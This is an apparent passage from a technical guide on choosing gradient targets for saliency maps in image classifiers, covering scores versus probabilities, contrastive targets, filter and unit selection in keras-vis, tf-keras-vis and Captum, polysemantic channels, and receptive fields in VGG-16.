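Numerical precision is a better reason to use scores. All the softmax derivatives approach zero as p_c approaches 1. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) shows the effect on Grad-CAM, which follows the same formula as pixel gradients until its final ReLU. When a ResNet-18 gave a photograph of an axolotl a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, the map from the score highlighted the animal, but the map from the probability did not.

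Rescaling cannot reliably repair such a map. The 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so a computer using them rounds this probability to exactly 1. The factor 1 − p_c then becomes zero, which removes the target's own gradient from the sum. In a two-class network, a lead of 18 points is enough to cause this.

The logarithm has the same problem, because ∇log p_c also contains the factor 1 − p_c. *GAUGE* (2026), a method for classifying inputs that combine several kinds of data, uses the score of the predicted class for this reason.

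### Adding the same function to every score

The case against using class scores is that their gradients can change while the network's predictions stay the same. Adding the same number g to every score multiplies every exponential in the softmax by exp(g), which cancels, so the probabilities don't change. Since g can differ from image to image, it can be any function of the pixels. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that a network with scores S_k(x) + g(x) makes the same predictions with the same confidence on every image as one with scores S_k(x), but its score gradients are ∇S_k + ∇g. A suitable g can therefore give the score map almost any appearance.

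In the example, adding 5x₂ to both scores changes them from 4 and −1 to 9 and 4. The probability of class 1 is still 0.9933, but the map for z₁ changes from (2, 0, −1, −1) to (2, 5, −1, −1), so pixel 2 goes from blank to brightest. Adding −2x₁ + x₃ + x₄ instead would make the whole map blank. Neither addition changes the gradients of p₁, log p₁ or z₁ − z₂, because the gradient of the added term, ∇g, cancels.

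Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, changed the class scores of VGG19, a network trained on ImageNet, without changing its softmax probabilities. They added up the activations of all channels at the top left position of the last pooling layer, multiplied the total by 10 and added the result to every class score. In Grad-CAM maps computed from the scores, the highlighted region moved to the upper left corner, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Maps computed from the probabilities stayed the same. Further training would not undo the change, because it does not affect the loss. Lerma and Lucas suggest that someone could tamper with a shared network in this way to undermine confidence in it.

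This experiment shows that a shared term can ruin a score map, but not that ordinary networks have a large one. The mathematics of training gives some reason to doubt it. Lerma and Lucas show that the derivative of the usual training loss with respect to the score S_k is p_k − t_k, where t_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The probabilities p_k and the values t_k each sum to 1, so these derivatives sum to zero. In the last dense layer, the weight changes therefore sum to zero across classes at every step of plain gradient descent, and the average weight vector keeps its initial value. Weight decay, a common addition that shrinks all weights during training, also shrinks this average. The average of all the score gradients should then be small in such a network, although similar classes can still have similar gradients.

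The probability gradient can also be sensitive to small changes in the loss. Srinivas and Fleuret add a small oscillating term, ε sin(mx), which changes the loss by at most ε but can change the gradient a great deal if m is large. This term slightly alters the network's outputs, whereas shifting all the scores equally leaves them unchanged.

Score gradients often resemble the object, which is puzzling if they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that exp(S_c(x)) acts as an unnormalised density, a measure of how typical the image x is of class c. The score gradient would then show which changes make the image more typical of class c, rather than what distinguishes class c from other classes.

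They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with four versions of an 18-layer network. One had ordinary training. Another used score matching, which fits the implied density to the real distribution of images, and a third did the opposite. The fourth had a penalty on large gradients. To check the implied densities, they generated images by raising each network's class scores and had a separate classifier try to recognise them:

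| Training | Accuracy on test photographs | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Opposite of score matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.6% | 80.1% |

Srinivas and Fleuret then used each network's gradients to find unimportant pixels, replaced them with the image's mean value and measured how well the network still classified the images. The networks trained with score matching and with the gradient penalty did best, and the one trained against score matching did worst. Gradients from the two best networks were also better than the ordinary network's own gradients for finding pixels unimportant to that network. This supports the proposal, since a map from a different network is more likely to succeed by reflecting the images than by reflecting the ordinary network's decisions. It also means that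 a map can do well in this test without describing the network it is meant to explain.

Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using score gradients to interpret a classifier. If there is no alternative, they recommend networks trained with score matching or the gradient penalty.

### Comparing a class with its rivals

*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) distinguishes the question "Why P?" from "Why P, rather than Q?" A natural target for the second question is the difference between the class scores, S_P − S_Q. A binary classifier with a single output already makes this comparison. Wang and Wang prove that, under gradient descent, its weights are equivalent to the difference between the two weight vectors of a two-output softmax classifier.

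With more than two classes, the user has to decide what to compare the class with. Wang and Wang consider the average of all other classes, the highest-scoring other class, and a weighted average of the others. In the weighted version, each rival's weight is its share of the probability left over by the target class, α_k = p_k/(1 − p_c). Rearranging the formula for ∇p_c shows that this is the same comparison that the probability makes:

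∇p_c = p_c(1 − p_c)(∇S_c − Σ_{k≠c} α_k ∇S_k)

The factor in front is the same for every pixel, so one backward pass from the probability gives the weighted comparison with all the rival classes. Subtracting the plain average or only the closest rival loses information. Wang and Wang found that subtracting the plain average hardly changed the Grad-CAM map for photographs of birds, as expected if training keeps that average small. Subtracting only the closest rival gives the top two classes maps that are exact negatives of each other, and it leaves out the third class.

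One of Wang and Wang's bird photographs shows why the comparison between classes can matter. The network gave it probabilities of 0.731 for northern fulmar and 0.221 for black-footed albatross. Wang and Wang then blurred the areas with negative values in the albatross map, which should raise the albatross probability. When they used the map from the class score, that probability fell to 0.013, because most of the bird is evidence for both species but stronger evidence for the fulmar. It rose to 0.835 when they used the map from the softmax probability.

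They repeated the test on a collection of 200 bird species, using images on which the second class had a probability above 0.1. They kept either the positive or the negative areas of each Grad-CAM map and blurred the rest. They then measured the class's share of the combined probability of the top two classes. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, ran the experiment again, and their figures stand in brackets:

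| Class and areas kept | Whole image | Map from score | Map from probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top class, positive areas | 0.710 (0.712) | 0.752 (0.747) | 0.845 (0.858) |
| Top class, negative areas | 0.710 (0.712) | 0.440 (0.428) | 0.248 (0.271) |
| Second class, positive areas | 0.290 (0.288) | 0.406 (0.461) | 0.776 (0.759) |
| Second class, negative areas | 0.290 (0.288) | 0.418 (0.402) | 0.137 (0.199) |

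The score and probability maps differ most clearly for the second class. In the original experiment, keeping the negative areas of its score map gave the class a slightly higher share (0.418) than keeping the positive areas (0.406), so the score map did not separate evidence for the class from evidence against it. Keeping the positive areas of the probability map made the second class overtake the first.

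Eriksson and colleagues object that these tests measure success by the probability, which favours maps computed from it. The objection applies most strongly to another of Wang and Wang's experiments, which moved every pixel a tiny step in the direction of its gradient's sign. Across nine networks and 50,000 ImageNet images, steps based on the probability raised the probability and the accuracy, while steps based on the score mainly raised the score. This result nearly follows from the definition of a gradient, which points in the direction that raises its own target fastest. The blurring test is better evidence because blurring changes the image a lot, and a gradient is only guaranteed to describe the effect of tiny changes.

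The choice of target matters less when one class dominates. On images where the second class had a probability below 0.1, Eriksson and colleagues found that the top class had an average share of 0.985. Keeping the top class's positive areas gave a share of 0.981 with the score map and 0.979 with the probability map, though keeping the negative areas still gave 0.442 and 0.351. They suggest that in such cases the other classes' gradients largely cancel, while the gradient of the dominant score is three to four times as large as the others.

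Wang and Wang conclude that maps from the score locate the object better, while maps from the probability contrast classes better. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) also finds that the score is better for locating the object with gradient-based methods, but that their overall performance varies between the two targets. Grad-CAM-type methods tended to do better with probabilities.

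Location becomes harder to judge when a photograph contains objects from two classes. In Cai's example, which shows a tiger cat and a boxer dog, the Grad-CAM map from the "tiger cat" score also highlighted the dog, while the map from the softmax probability did not. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) had earlier modified a method that produced the same map for a zebra and an elephant in one photograph. The modified, contrastive method likewise separated the two animals.

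### Targets that combine the advantages

Cai proposes the target S_c + log p_c, which keeps the contrast between classes. When the network is confident in class c, the gradient of log p_c becomes small, but the gradient of S_c remains, so the map does not vanish. However, as with S_c alone, adding the same function of the input to every class score can change the map, because that function cancels only in the log p_c term.

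Another possible target is the log-odds of the class:

log(p_c/(1 − p_c)) = S_c − log Σ_{k≠c} exp(S_k)

The gradient of the log-odds is the weighted comparison ∇S_c − Σ_{k≠c} α_k ∇S_k, without the factor p_c(1 − p_c). High confidence therefore does not shrink the map, and adding the same function to every score does not change it. Computing the log-odds from the scores, as on the right-hand side, also avoids rounding p_c to 1. In the two-class example, the log-odds are z₁ − z₂ = 5 and the gradient is (3, 0, −1, −2). However, the weights α_k add up to 1 even when every other class is extremely unlikely, so the axolotl's map would show a comparison with classes to which the network gave almost no probability.

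In *Beyond Softmax*, Oh and Noh (2025) change the network instead of the target. They freeze the trained classifier and add a second output layer with a separate yes-or-no output for each class. Each output depends only on its own class's score, so adding a function to the scores would change the outputs. They still use the original layer to choose the class, but compute the map from the new one.

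Their results are mixed but mostly positive. One of their measures is the average drop in confidence when only the highlighted areas of a photograph remain. This drop shrank from 44.2% to 13.9% for class activation maps of birds with ResNet-50, but grew from 31.5% to 43.6% for cars with VGG-16. On ImageNet, the share of images with both the class and the location correct rose from 37.0% to 44.7% for Grad-CAM with VGG-16, but fell slightly with ResNet-50, from 41.1% to 40.3%. The maps also describe the new output layer, not the one that made the prediction.

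When a network misclassifies an image, Eriksson and colleagues recommend comparing the correct class directly with the predicted one, even if the network was confident. This needs no extra training. If the network labels a dog "wolf", the user can take S_wolf − S_dog as the target by setting the selector to 1 for "wolf", −1 for "dog" and 0 for every other class. The signed map is positive where brightening a pixel would raise the "wolf" score relative to the "dog" score, and negative where it would help to correct the mistake.

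## Choosing a whole filter in a convolutional layer

In keras-vis, the `filter_indices` argument selects a class, such as "wolf", when `layer_idx` refers to the final dense layer, and a filter when `layer_idx` refers to a convolutional layer. *What is Saliency?* says the map for a filter shows which parts of the image influence that filter. Both indices are integers, but a filter index specifies less than a class index does.

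Unlike the class outputs, filters have no assigned meaning. Swapping two filters, along with the weights applied to their outputs in the next layer, would leave every prediction unchanged. The numbering is therefore arbitrary and depends on the random weights at the start of training, so filter 5 in one network has no connection with filter 5 in another, even if both networks were trained on the same photographs.

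A filter index also doesn't fully specify the target, because a filter has one unit per position. In the first layer of the invented network described earlier, each filter has 224 × 224 = 50,176 units. In lecture slides that reproduce a diagram by Olah and colleagues, Koop (2021) writes a single neuron as `layer[x,y,z]` and a channel as `layer[:,:,z]`, where the colons stand for all positions.

### Reducing a feature map to one number

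In tf-keras-vis, `CategoricalScore` can select either a class or a filter. An example in the package's README, copied at ecosyste.ms, cuts the VGG16 network off at a convolutional layer and passes `CategoricalScore` a filter index instead of a class index. In the source code, the function averages all the output values at that index on the last axis, separately for each image. For a convolutional layer, the target is therefore the mean of the filter's feature map. A dense layer has only one value per image at that index, so averaging leaves it unchanged.

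keras-vis applies the same rule. Its documentation refers only to the activation of a set of filters, but its code averages each chosen feature map over all positions and adds up the averages.

Captum, an interpretability library for PyTorch, lets the user select a unit with a single integer only if the layer's output is a plain list. For a convolutional layer, the user gives one entry per axis. Captum's example layer has 12 filters with 32 × 32 units each, and `(4, 1, 2)` selects the unit of filter 4 at row 1, column 2, counting from zero. If the user replaces the row and column with slices that cover both axes in full, Captum computes the gradient of the sum of filter 4's 1,024 units.

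The choice between sum and mean matters only when comparing raw gradient values, for example between layers whose feature maps differ in size.

*Visualizing what convnets learn* (fchollet, 2020) averages a feature map after removing two rows or columns of units from each side, to avoid border effects. An earlier post, *How convolutional neural networks see the world* (Chollet, 2016), averages over every position. Units near the border often have padding in their receptive fields, and an edge detector can respond to the jump between the photograph and the padding. Both programs generate images by activation maximisation, but a user can also take the gradient of the same target at a photograph. On a 12 × 12 feature map, the crop discards 80 of the 144 units, so a pattern close to the edge of the photograph may contribute little to the target.

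A user can also take the largest value in the feature map. Captum allows this because it accepts any function that turns the layer's output into one number per image. Taking the maximum selects a single unit, whose position depends on the image.

The reductions give different maps for filter A in the four-pixel network, where the image is (3, 1, 0, 2) and the filter's outputs after the ReLU are 2, 1 and 0:

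| Target | Weights on positions 1, 2 and 3 | Value | Gradient for the four pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | (1/3, 0, −1/3, 0) |
| Sum | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | (1, 0, −1, 0) |
| Mean without the first and last positions | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | (0, 1, −1, 0) |
| Maximum | 1, 0, 0 | 2 | (1, −1, 0, 0) |
| Sum before the ReLU | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | (1, 0, 0, −1) |

Pixel 2 is blank in the maps for the mean and the sum, but as bright as any other pixel in the maps for the cropped mean and the maximum. If a map is labeled only "filter A", readers can't tell which of these targets produced it.

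### Pixels whose effects cancel

Pixel 2 is blank in the map for the mean for the same reason as in the class map. If it brightens by 0.5, the first unit falls from 2 to 1.5 and the second rises from 1 to 1.5. The total stays at 3, so zero is the correct derivative of the filter's overall response, but it doesn't show that both units changed.

A user can make such pixels visible by computing a separate map for each unit and adding up the magnitudes. The two active units have the maps (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, −1, 0), so the magnitudes add up to (1, 2, 1, 0), and pixel 2 is the brightest. This sum shows how strongly each pixel affects the filter's individual units, whereas the gradient of the mean shows how each pixel affects their average.

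Separate maps are expensive, because a filter with 50,176 units can need that many backward passes. Random signs offer a cheaper estimate. If each unit i receives a weight sᵢ of 1 or −1 at random, and gᵢ is the unit's derivative with respect to a given pixel, then the expected square of the combined derivative is

E[(Σ sᵢgᵢ)²] = Σ gᵢ²

The products of different units' gradients average out to zero, leaving only the squares. Averaging the squared results of a few dozen passes, each with new random signs, therefore approximates the sum of squared gradients over all units. This sum is (−1)² + 1² = 2 for pixel 2 and 1 for pixel 1.

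Cancellation can blank out large areas. Suppose a row of 100 pixels darkens steadily from left to right. Filter A is active at all 99 positions, but almost everything in the sum drops out:

(x₁ − x₂) + (x₂ − x₃) + … + (x₉₉ − x₁₀₀) = x₁ − x₁₀₀

The map marks the two end pixels and leaves the 98 between them blank, although the filter responds along the entire row. A user who takes the map to show where the filter responds would wrongly conclude that it responds only at the ends. The filter's activations, which need only a forward pass, directly show where it responds.

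In a first layer with stride 1, the derivative of the sum with respect to any pixel equals the total of the weights that connect the pixel to active units. If every unit that covers the pixel is active, this total includes all the filter's weights for the pixel's colour channel. An edge detector's weights usually add up to roughly zero, so its map is dark inside any area where the filter is active throughout. A filter that averages its surroundings has only positive weights, so they don't cancel. In deeper layers, receptive fields cover much of the photograph, so a single pixel can affect many units of the same feature map, with more chances to raise some and lower others.

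### Before or after the ReLU

The README example for tf-keras-vis also applies `ReplaceToLinear`, which removes the softmax from a classifier. When the network ends at a convolutional layer with a ReLU activation, the option removes the ReLU instead, so the target becomes the filter's mean response before negative values are set to zero. Captum users can get the same target without noticing by choosing the convolution, because in PyTorch a convolution and the ReLU after it are normally separate layers.

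In the four-pixel example, removing the ReLU restores the −2 at position 3. The sum falls to 1 and its gradient becomes (1, 0, 0, −1), so the map highlights pixel 4 instead of pixel 3. Without the ReLU, a first-layer filter's sum is a linear function of the pixels, so its map is identical for every image of the same size. Maps of deeper filters still vary with the image because the ReLUs in the layers below remain.

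Silent filters are the main reason to use the response before the ReLU. On the image (0, 1, 2, 3), filter A gives −1 at all three positions, so the ReLU outputs only zeros and the saliency map is blank. The response before the ReLU still has a gradient, which shows what changes to the image would bring the filter closer to responding. In Captum, `attribute_to_neuron_input=True` selects the values that enter a layer instead of those that leave it.

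A blank map doesn't prove that a filter isn't responding, since cancellation can also blank out pixels. It is easier to misread a bright map as a strong response, because keras-vis normalises the gradient before returning it. A filter that barely responds can then produce a map as bright as one that responds strongly. Printing the target's value next to the map shows how strongly the filter responds, if at all.

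Activation maximisation also has no gradient to follow if it starts from an image on which the filter is silent. Debian's *conv_filter_visualization.py*, a copy of an older Keras example, returns `None` when it cannot generate an image for a filter.

### Several filters at once

keras-vis accepts a list of filter indices and uses the sum of the filters' means as the target. *What is Activation Maximization?* suggests a playful use of such lists with classes, to see what a "cat-fish" might look like. In activation maximisation, a combined target can create an image that mixes both patterns. In a saliency map the photograph stays as it is, and the combined map is just the sum of the separate maps.

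For filters A and B in the example, the summed responses have gradients (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 0, −1, 1), which add up to (1, 0, −2, 1). Pixel 3 has the largest magnitude because it is darker than both its neighbours in the image, so brightening it weakens both the drop on its left and the rise on its right. The combined map does not show which filter is responsible for which pixel. Opposite effects can also cancel, as when a user combines classes, so separate maps are safer.

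If the user gives no filter index, keras-vis selects every filter in the layer. In a layer with 512 filters, it therefore adds up 512 maps, and the resulting picture reflects the layer's total activity.

In tf-keras-vis, a list of filters assigns one filter to each image in the batch, as a list of classes does, so including the same photograph twice gives separate maps for two filters in a single call. In Captum, a slice such as 4 to 6 on the filter axis selects adjacent filters, and the user has to write a function to combine non-adjacent ones.

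### Which axis holds the filters

Keras usually stores a convolutional layer's output as height × width × filters, whereas PyTorch puts the filters first. keras-vis and the older Keras example that Debian distributes handle both orders, while `CategoricalScore` always uses the last axis.

`CategoricalScore(4)` selects column 4 of every feature map when the layer's output has shape 12 × 32 × 32, with the filters first. The target is the mean of 12 × 32 = 384 units from all 12 filters, instead of the 1,024 units of one filter. The function checks the index only against the length of the last axis, so it accepts index 20 in a layer with 12 filters. The mistake is easy to spot in an early layer, because only a narrow vertical strip of the saliency map has any gradient, but deeper units have receptive fields wide enough to hide this pattern.

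### What one map can show about a filter

A filter map shows which pixels would change the filter's overall response in one image. The gradient for another photograph can be entirely different, so one map does not describe the filter in general. The map also does not show whether any class uses the filter, because cutting the connections from filter A to both class scores would leave its map unchanged.

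Researchers usually find out what a filter detects by collecting the images that activate it most, and the choice of reduction affects which images they collect. If one unit in a feature map of 100 has the value 10 and the rest are zero, the mean is 0.1, but if every unit has the value 1, the mean is 1. Ranking images by the mean therefore favours textures that fill the frame, such as grass, while ranking them by the maximum favours small, isolated patterns, such as an eye. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) avoids the choice by ranking every position of a feature map separately, so one photograph can appear in the collection several times.

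Such collections often contain more than one kind of pattern. Researchers call a filter polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated patterns. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in 2024 near the end of ResNet-50, a convolutional network for classifying photographs. Unit 1929 responded to lipstick and wild boars, and unit 696 to hedge mazes and toy terriers. Unit 1506 responded to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. Clock faces and combination locks may be one visual pattern, since both have round dials, but lipstick and wild boars share no obvious pattern.

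### Testing whether a filter mixes patterns

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) devised a test to distinguish a shared pattern from a mixture. They multiplied each channel's activations in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 by the gradient of a class score and summed the products over all positions. They counted a channel as relevant to a class if it supplied more than 3% of the layer's total in more than 75% of that class's training images.

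A channel can be relevant to two dog breeds simply because both have fur. Hesse and colleagues therefore calculated how much each channel in the previous layer contributed, on average, to this channel's response for each of the two classes. If the same earlier channels are responsible in both cases, the two lists of contributions point in similar directions. The researchers counted a channel as polysemantic if the cosine similarity of the lists, which is 1 for identical directions, was below 0.5.

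Channel 1660 met this definition for digital clocks and cauliflowers, with a similarity of 0.47. That is close to the cutoff, which Hesse and colleagues picked by hand, so the label alone is weak evidence. They got stronger evidence by replacing each polysemantic channel with two copies and removing from each copy the connections that mainly served the other pattern. A third channel corrected for whatever both copies still shared, so the network's output stayed the same. On validation images, the copies' average responses were 114% and 125% of the original response for their own pattern, and −9% and −21% for the other. The original channels had evidently combined two largely separate sets of inputs.

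The result covers one layer of one network and only patterns that line up with class labels. Hesse and colleagues also don't report how many of the layer's channels met their definition, so the experiment shows that such filters exist but not how common they are.

A saliency map can easily miss the mixture. Suppose a unit in a later layer of the four-pixel network adds up the responses of filters A and B, so that it responds to falling and to rising brightness:

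| Image | Active filter | Map for the later unit |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 1, 0) | A | (1, 0, 0, −1) |
| (0, 1, 2, 3) | B | (−1, 0, 0, 1) |

Each map shows only the pattern that is present, because the inactive filter's ReLUs block its part of the gradient. If the display shows magnitudes, as keras-vis does by default, the two maps look identical. Similarly, a map for channel 1660 on a photograph of a clock could highlight the clock without showing that the channel also responds to cauliflowers, so someone who looked at ten photographs of clocks would probably call it a clock detector.

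### Why filters mix patterns, and how to separate them

*MonoQPM* (2026) gives two reasons why units encode several concepts. A layer may have to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, or the benefits of storing concepts redundantly may outweigh the interference between them. Hesse and colleagues expect concepts to share a channel mainly if they rarely occur together, as with a beak and a car mirror, because they interfere only when both are present.

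Another explanation is that nothing strongly pushes a network to give each concept its own unit. In a linear network, an engineer could replace a layer's units with mixtures of them and adjust the next layer to undo the mixing, without changing any output. A ReLU acts on each unit separately, so most such mixing would change the output. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* notes that such nonlinear functions make networks more likely to concentrate meaning in individual units, but do not eliminate polysemantic ones.

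Polysemanticity also appears to increase with depth. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) scored every channel in two stages of a network, layer3 and the deeper layer4. The median channel in layer4 scored as more polysemantic than three quarters of the channels in layer3. The highest-scoring layer3 channels tended to respond to textures and simple shapes such as fur, stripes and arches, while those in layer4 responded to more complex object parts. This suggests particular caution with deep filters, although a comparison of two stages can't establish a rule for all networks.

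Recent methods split a polysemantic unit into parts that a user can examine separately. Bağcı and colleagues start with the positions where the unit responds most strongly. At each position they multiply the unit's weights by the activations of the previous layer, which gives the exact contribution of each unit in that layer. They group positions with similar contributions, treat each group as a concept, and divide the original weights among new subunits, one for each concept. The subunits' responses always add up to the original unit's response before its activation function.

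Because of this additivity, the subunits' saliency maps also add up exactly to the original unit's map. For a photograph of a clock and a cauliflower, a user could therefore split the map of channel 1660 into one part for each object. Sparse autoencoders, a more common way to separate concepts, are additional networks trained to re-express a layer's activations, usually with some loss of information. A saliency map of one of their features therefore also depends on a component outside the original network.

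Bağcı and colleagues ran their main experiments on DINOv2, a vision transformer rather than a convolutional network. Splitting its units raised a coherence score for the images that activate each unit from 36.2 to 64.9, while classification accuracy stayed at 84.3%. DUNE came first on two of three measures of how well units match single concepts, and second on the third. Bağcı and colleagues caution that these measures are proxies and may not fully capture whether a unit represents one concept that people can recognise.

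*MonoQPM* makes its predictions from the separated concepts. Both splitting methods have restrictions when applied to an existing convolutional network. The procedure of Hesse and colleagues needs class labels and handles two patterns at a time. DUNE needs no labels, but the only convolutions it covers are those with 1 × 1 filters, so it can't split any filters in VGG16's convolutional layers, which are all 3 × 3.

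## Choosing a single unit at one position

A filter index doesn't specify which of the filter's units to explain, and averaging over positions can hide opposite effects. Specifying a row and column as well selects a single unit, so the target is one number that the network itself computes.

The `NeuronGradient` example on Captum's *Neuron Attribution* documentation page uses the selector `(4, 1, 2)` to choose one of the 32 × 32 units in filter 4 of a layer with 12 filters.

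The row and column refer to the feature map, not the input image. In this example, the input is a 32 × 32 colour image. If the filters are 3 × 3, with stride 1 and one pixel of padding, the feature map is also 32 × 32, and the unit depends on pixel rows 0 to 2 and columns 1 to 3. Its saliency map has at most 27 non-zero values out of 3,072, whereas a map for the whole filter can cover the entire image.

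Captum applies the same selector to every image in a batch. If a dog is on the left of one photograph and on the right of the next, the two maps are for the same position, but that position contains different things in each photograph.

### Active and inactive units

In the four-pixel network, filter A has three units on the image (3, 1, 0, 2):

| Unit of filter A | Value before ReLU | Value after ReLU | Gradient before ReLU | Gradient after ReLU |
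|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 2 | 2 | (1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 0, 0) |
| Position 2 | 1 | 1 | (0, 1, −1, 0) | (0, 1, −1, 0) |
| Position 3 | −2 | 0 | (0, 0, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |

The separate maps reveal the opposite effects of pixel 2, which cancel in the map for the filter's sum.

For an active unit, the gradient is the same before and after the ReLU, because the ReLU returns its input unchanged. The choice between them therefore matters only for the inactive unit at position 3. As with a silent filter, its map is blank after the ReLU. The gradient before the ReLU shows that the unit would come closer to responding if pixel 3 became brighter or pixel 4 darker. The unit's value before the ReLU is −2, so brightening pixel 3 by 3 would raise it to 1.

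In Captum, the result depends on the chosen layer as well as on the option `attribute_to_neuron_input`:

| Chosen layer | `attribute_to_neuron_input` | What the selector picks | Map for position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | False (the default) | The unit after the ReLU | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| ReLU | True | The unit before the ReLU | (0, 0, 1, −1) |
| Convolution | False | The unit before the ReLU | (0, 0, 1, −1) |
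| Convolution | True | A value that enters the convolution | None for this unit |

The last row is easy to get wrong. Captum's code for a related method reads a layer's input just before the layer runs and its output just after. The input to a first convolution is the image, so a selector applied to that input would pick a pixel value, whose gradient with respect to the image is 1 at that pixel and 0 everywhere else. In the 12-filter example, `(4, 1, 2)` would be invalid because a colour image has only three channels.

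### The receptive field in VGG-16

A unit in a deeper layer depends on a larger region of the image. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a formula for the width r of that region in a network without branches:

r = 1 + Σ (k_l − 1) × s₁ × s₂ × … × s_{l−1}

Here k_l is the width of the filter or pooling window in layer l, s_l is its stride, and the sum runs over all layers up to the unit. A window of width k takes in k − 1 neighbours from the layer below, and the strides of the earlier layers determine how many pixels apart those neighbours are. A ReLU has a width of 1, so it adds nothing to the sum.

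VGG-16 is a convenient case because it repeats the same two operations. The layer list in *Deep Learning for Visual Recognition* (2016), a master's thesis, has 13 convolutions with 3 × 3 filters and stride 1, divided into five blocks, each of which ends with 2 × 2 max pooling at stride 2. In the first block, neighbouring units are one pixel apart, so each convolution adds two pixels to the width. Every pooling layer doubles the spacing:

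| Block | Spacing of units in pixels | Added by each convolution | Width after each convolution | Width after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3, 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 10, 14 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24, 32, 40 | 44 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 60, 76, 92 | 100 |
| 5 | 16 | 32 | 132, 164, 196 | 212 |

A unit in the last convolutional layer has a receptive field of 196 × 196 pixels. *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) lists the same size.

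On a 224 × 224-pixel photograph, this layer has 14 × 14 positions. Araujo and colleagues also show how to find each unit's region from the strides and padding. For position u along one axis, counting from zero, the region runs from pixel 16u − 90 to pixel 16u + 105. It lies wholly inside the photograph only at positions 6 and 7 on each axis, so just four of the 196 units in each feature map have a full receptive field. The region of the unit at position (0, 0) starts 90 pixels outside the frame and covers only 106 × 106 pixels of the photograph.

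A unit's gradient is zero outside its receptive field, so the corner unit's map must be blank on 78% of the photograph, regardless of the filter or the photograph. A compact bright patch in such a map is therefore not evidence that the unit detects something compact, such as an eye. A class score's map has no such restriction, because VGG-16's dense layers connect the score to every position, and so to every pixel.

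Pixels inside the receptive field can also have zero gradient. Suppose a second layer in the four-pixel network adds neighbouring outputs of filter A after the ReLU. Its first unit depends on pixels 1 to 3 and has the map (1, 0, −1, 0), where pixel 2 is zero because its two contributions cancel. Its second unit depends on pixels 2 to 4 and has the map (0, 1, −1, 0), where pixel 4 is zero because filter A's third unit is inactive. Either value could be nonzero on another image, but pixel 4 is always zero in the first unit's map because it lies outside that unit's receptive field.

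Mahendran and Vedaldi computed maps for units in the last pooling layer of VGG-16, and these maps seemed to pick out one part of a photograph. They attribute the apparent localisation to the units' limited receptive field, because a backward pass through random filter weights also gave a response confined to one area. They then raised every value in one of their maps to the power of 0.1, which turns a millionth of the maximum into a quarter of it. The visible patch grew to the unit's full receptive field, which showed that the outer pixels had values too faint to see in the original map.

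In many later networks, the receptive field does not limit which input pixels can have a nonzero gradient. Araujo and colleagues calculate that it is 483 pixels wide for the final feature map of ResNet-50 and 3,039 for Inception-ResNet-v2, both far wider than the usual input. Maps for central units in these networks can still have a bright centre and dim surroundings, which the size of the receptive field cannot explain.

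### The effective receptive field

Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied how a unit's sensitivity varies within its receptive field. They set the backward signal to 1 at a layer's central unit and to 0 everywhere else, which produces a saliency map for that unit, and averaged the maps over many inputs. They call the region with a non-negligible gradient the effective receptive field, and the full region the theoretical receptive field. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) instead uses "effective" for the full region.

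Central pixels have more influence because more routes lead from them to the unit. Suppose the input is a row of pixels and each layer applies a filter of width 3 whose weights all equal 1. After two layers, the five pixels in the receptive field have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 routes to the unit, and these counts are also the gradients. After ten layers, the receptive field is 21 pixels wide, with one route from each end pixel and 8,953 from the middle one.

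As layers accumulate, this profile approaches a Gaussian, or bell curve. For n layers of filters with width k and equal weights, Luo and colleagues derive its standard deviation:

σ = √(n(k² − 1) / 12)

With filters of width 3, σ is 2.6 pixels after ten layers and 5.2 after forty. The theoretical width grows faster, from 21 to 81 pixels, so the bright centre takes up a shrinking share of the receptive field.

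Real filters have both positive and negative weights. If the weights are random with a mean of zero, the average gradient is zero at every pixel, but its variance follows the same bell curve. The derivation assumes that the weights in every layer have the same distribution. For networks with ReLUs, it also assumes that whether each ReLU is on or off is independent of the weights, which is not true of a trained network. In simulations with untrained networks, Luo and colleagues found that the size of the effective field grew roughly as depth to the power 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5.

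Luo and colleagues trained a network with 16 residual blocks to label the parts of street scenes. Units in its top layer had a theoretical receptive field of 505 × 505 pixels. Training increased the diameter of the effective field from about 100 pixels to about 150, but it still covered only about 7% of the theoretical area. The visible extent of a unit's map therefore depends partly on what the network has learned, although Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute it to the architecture.

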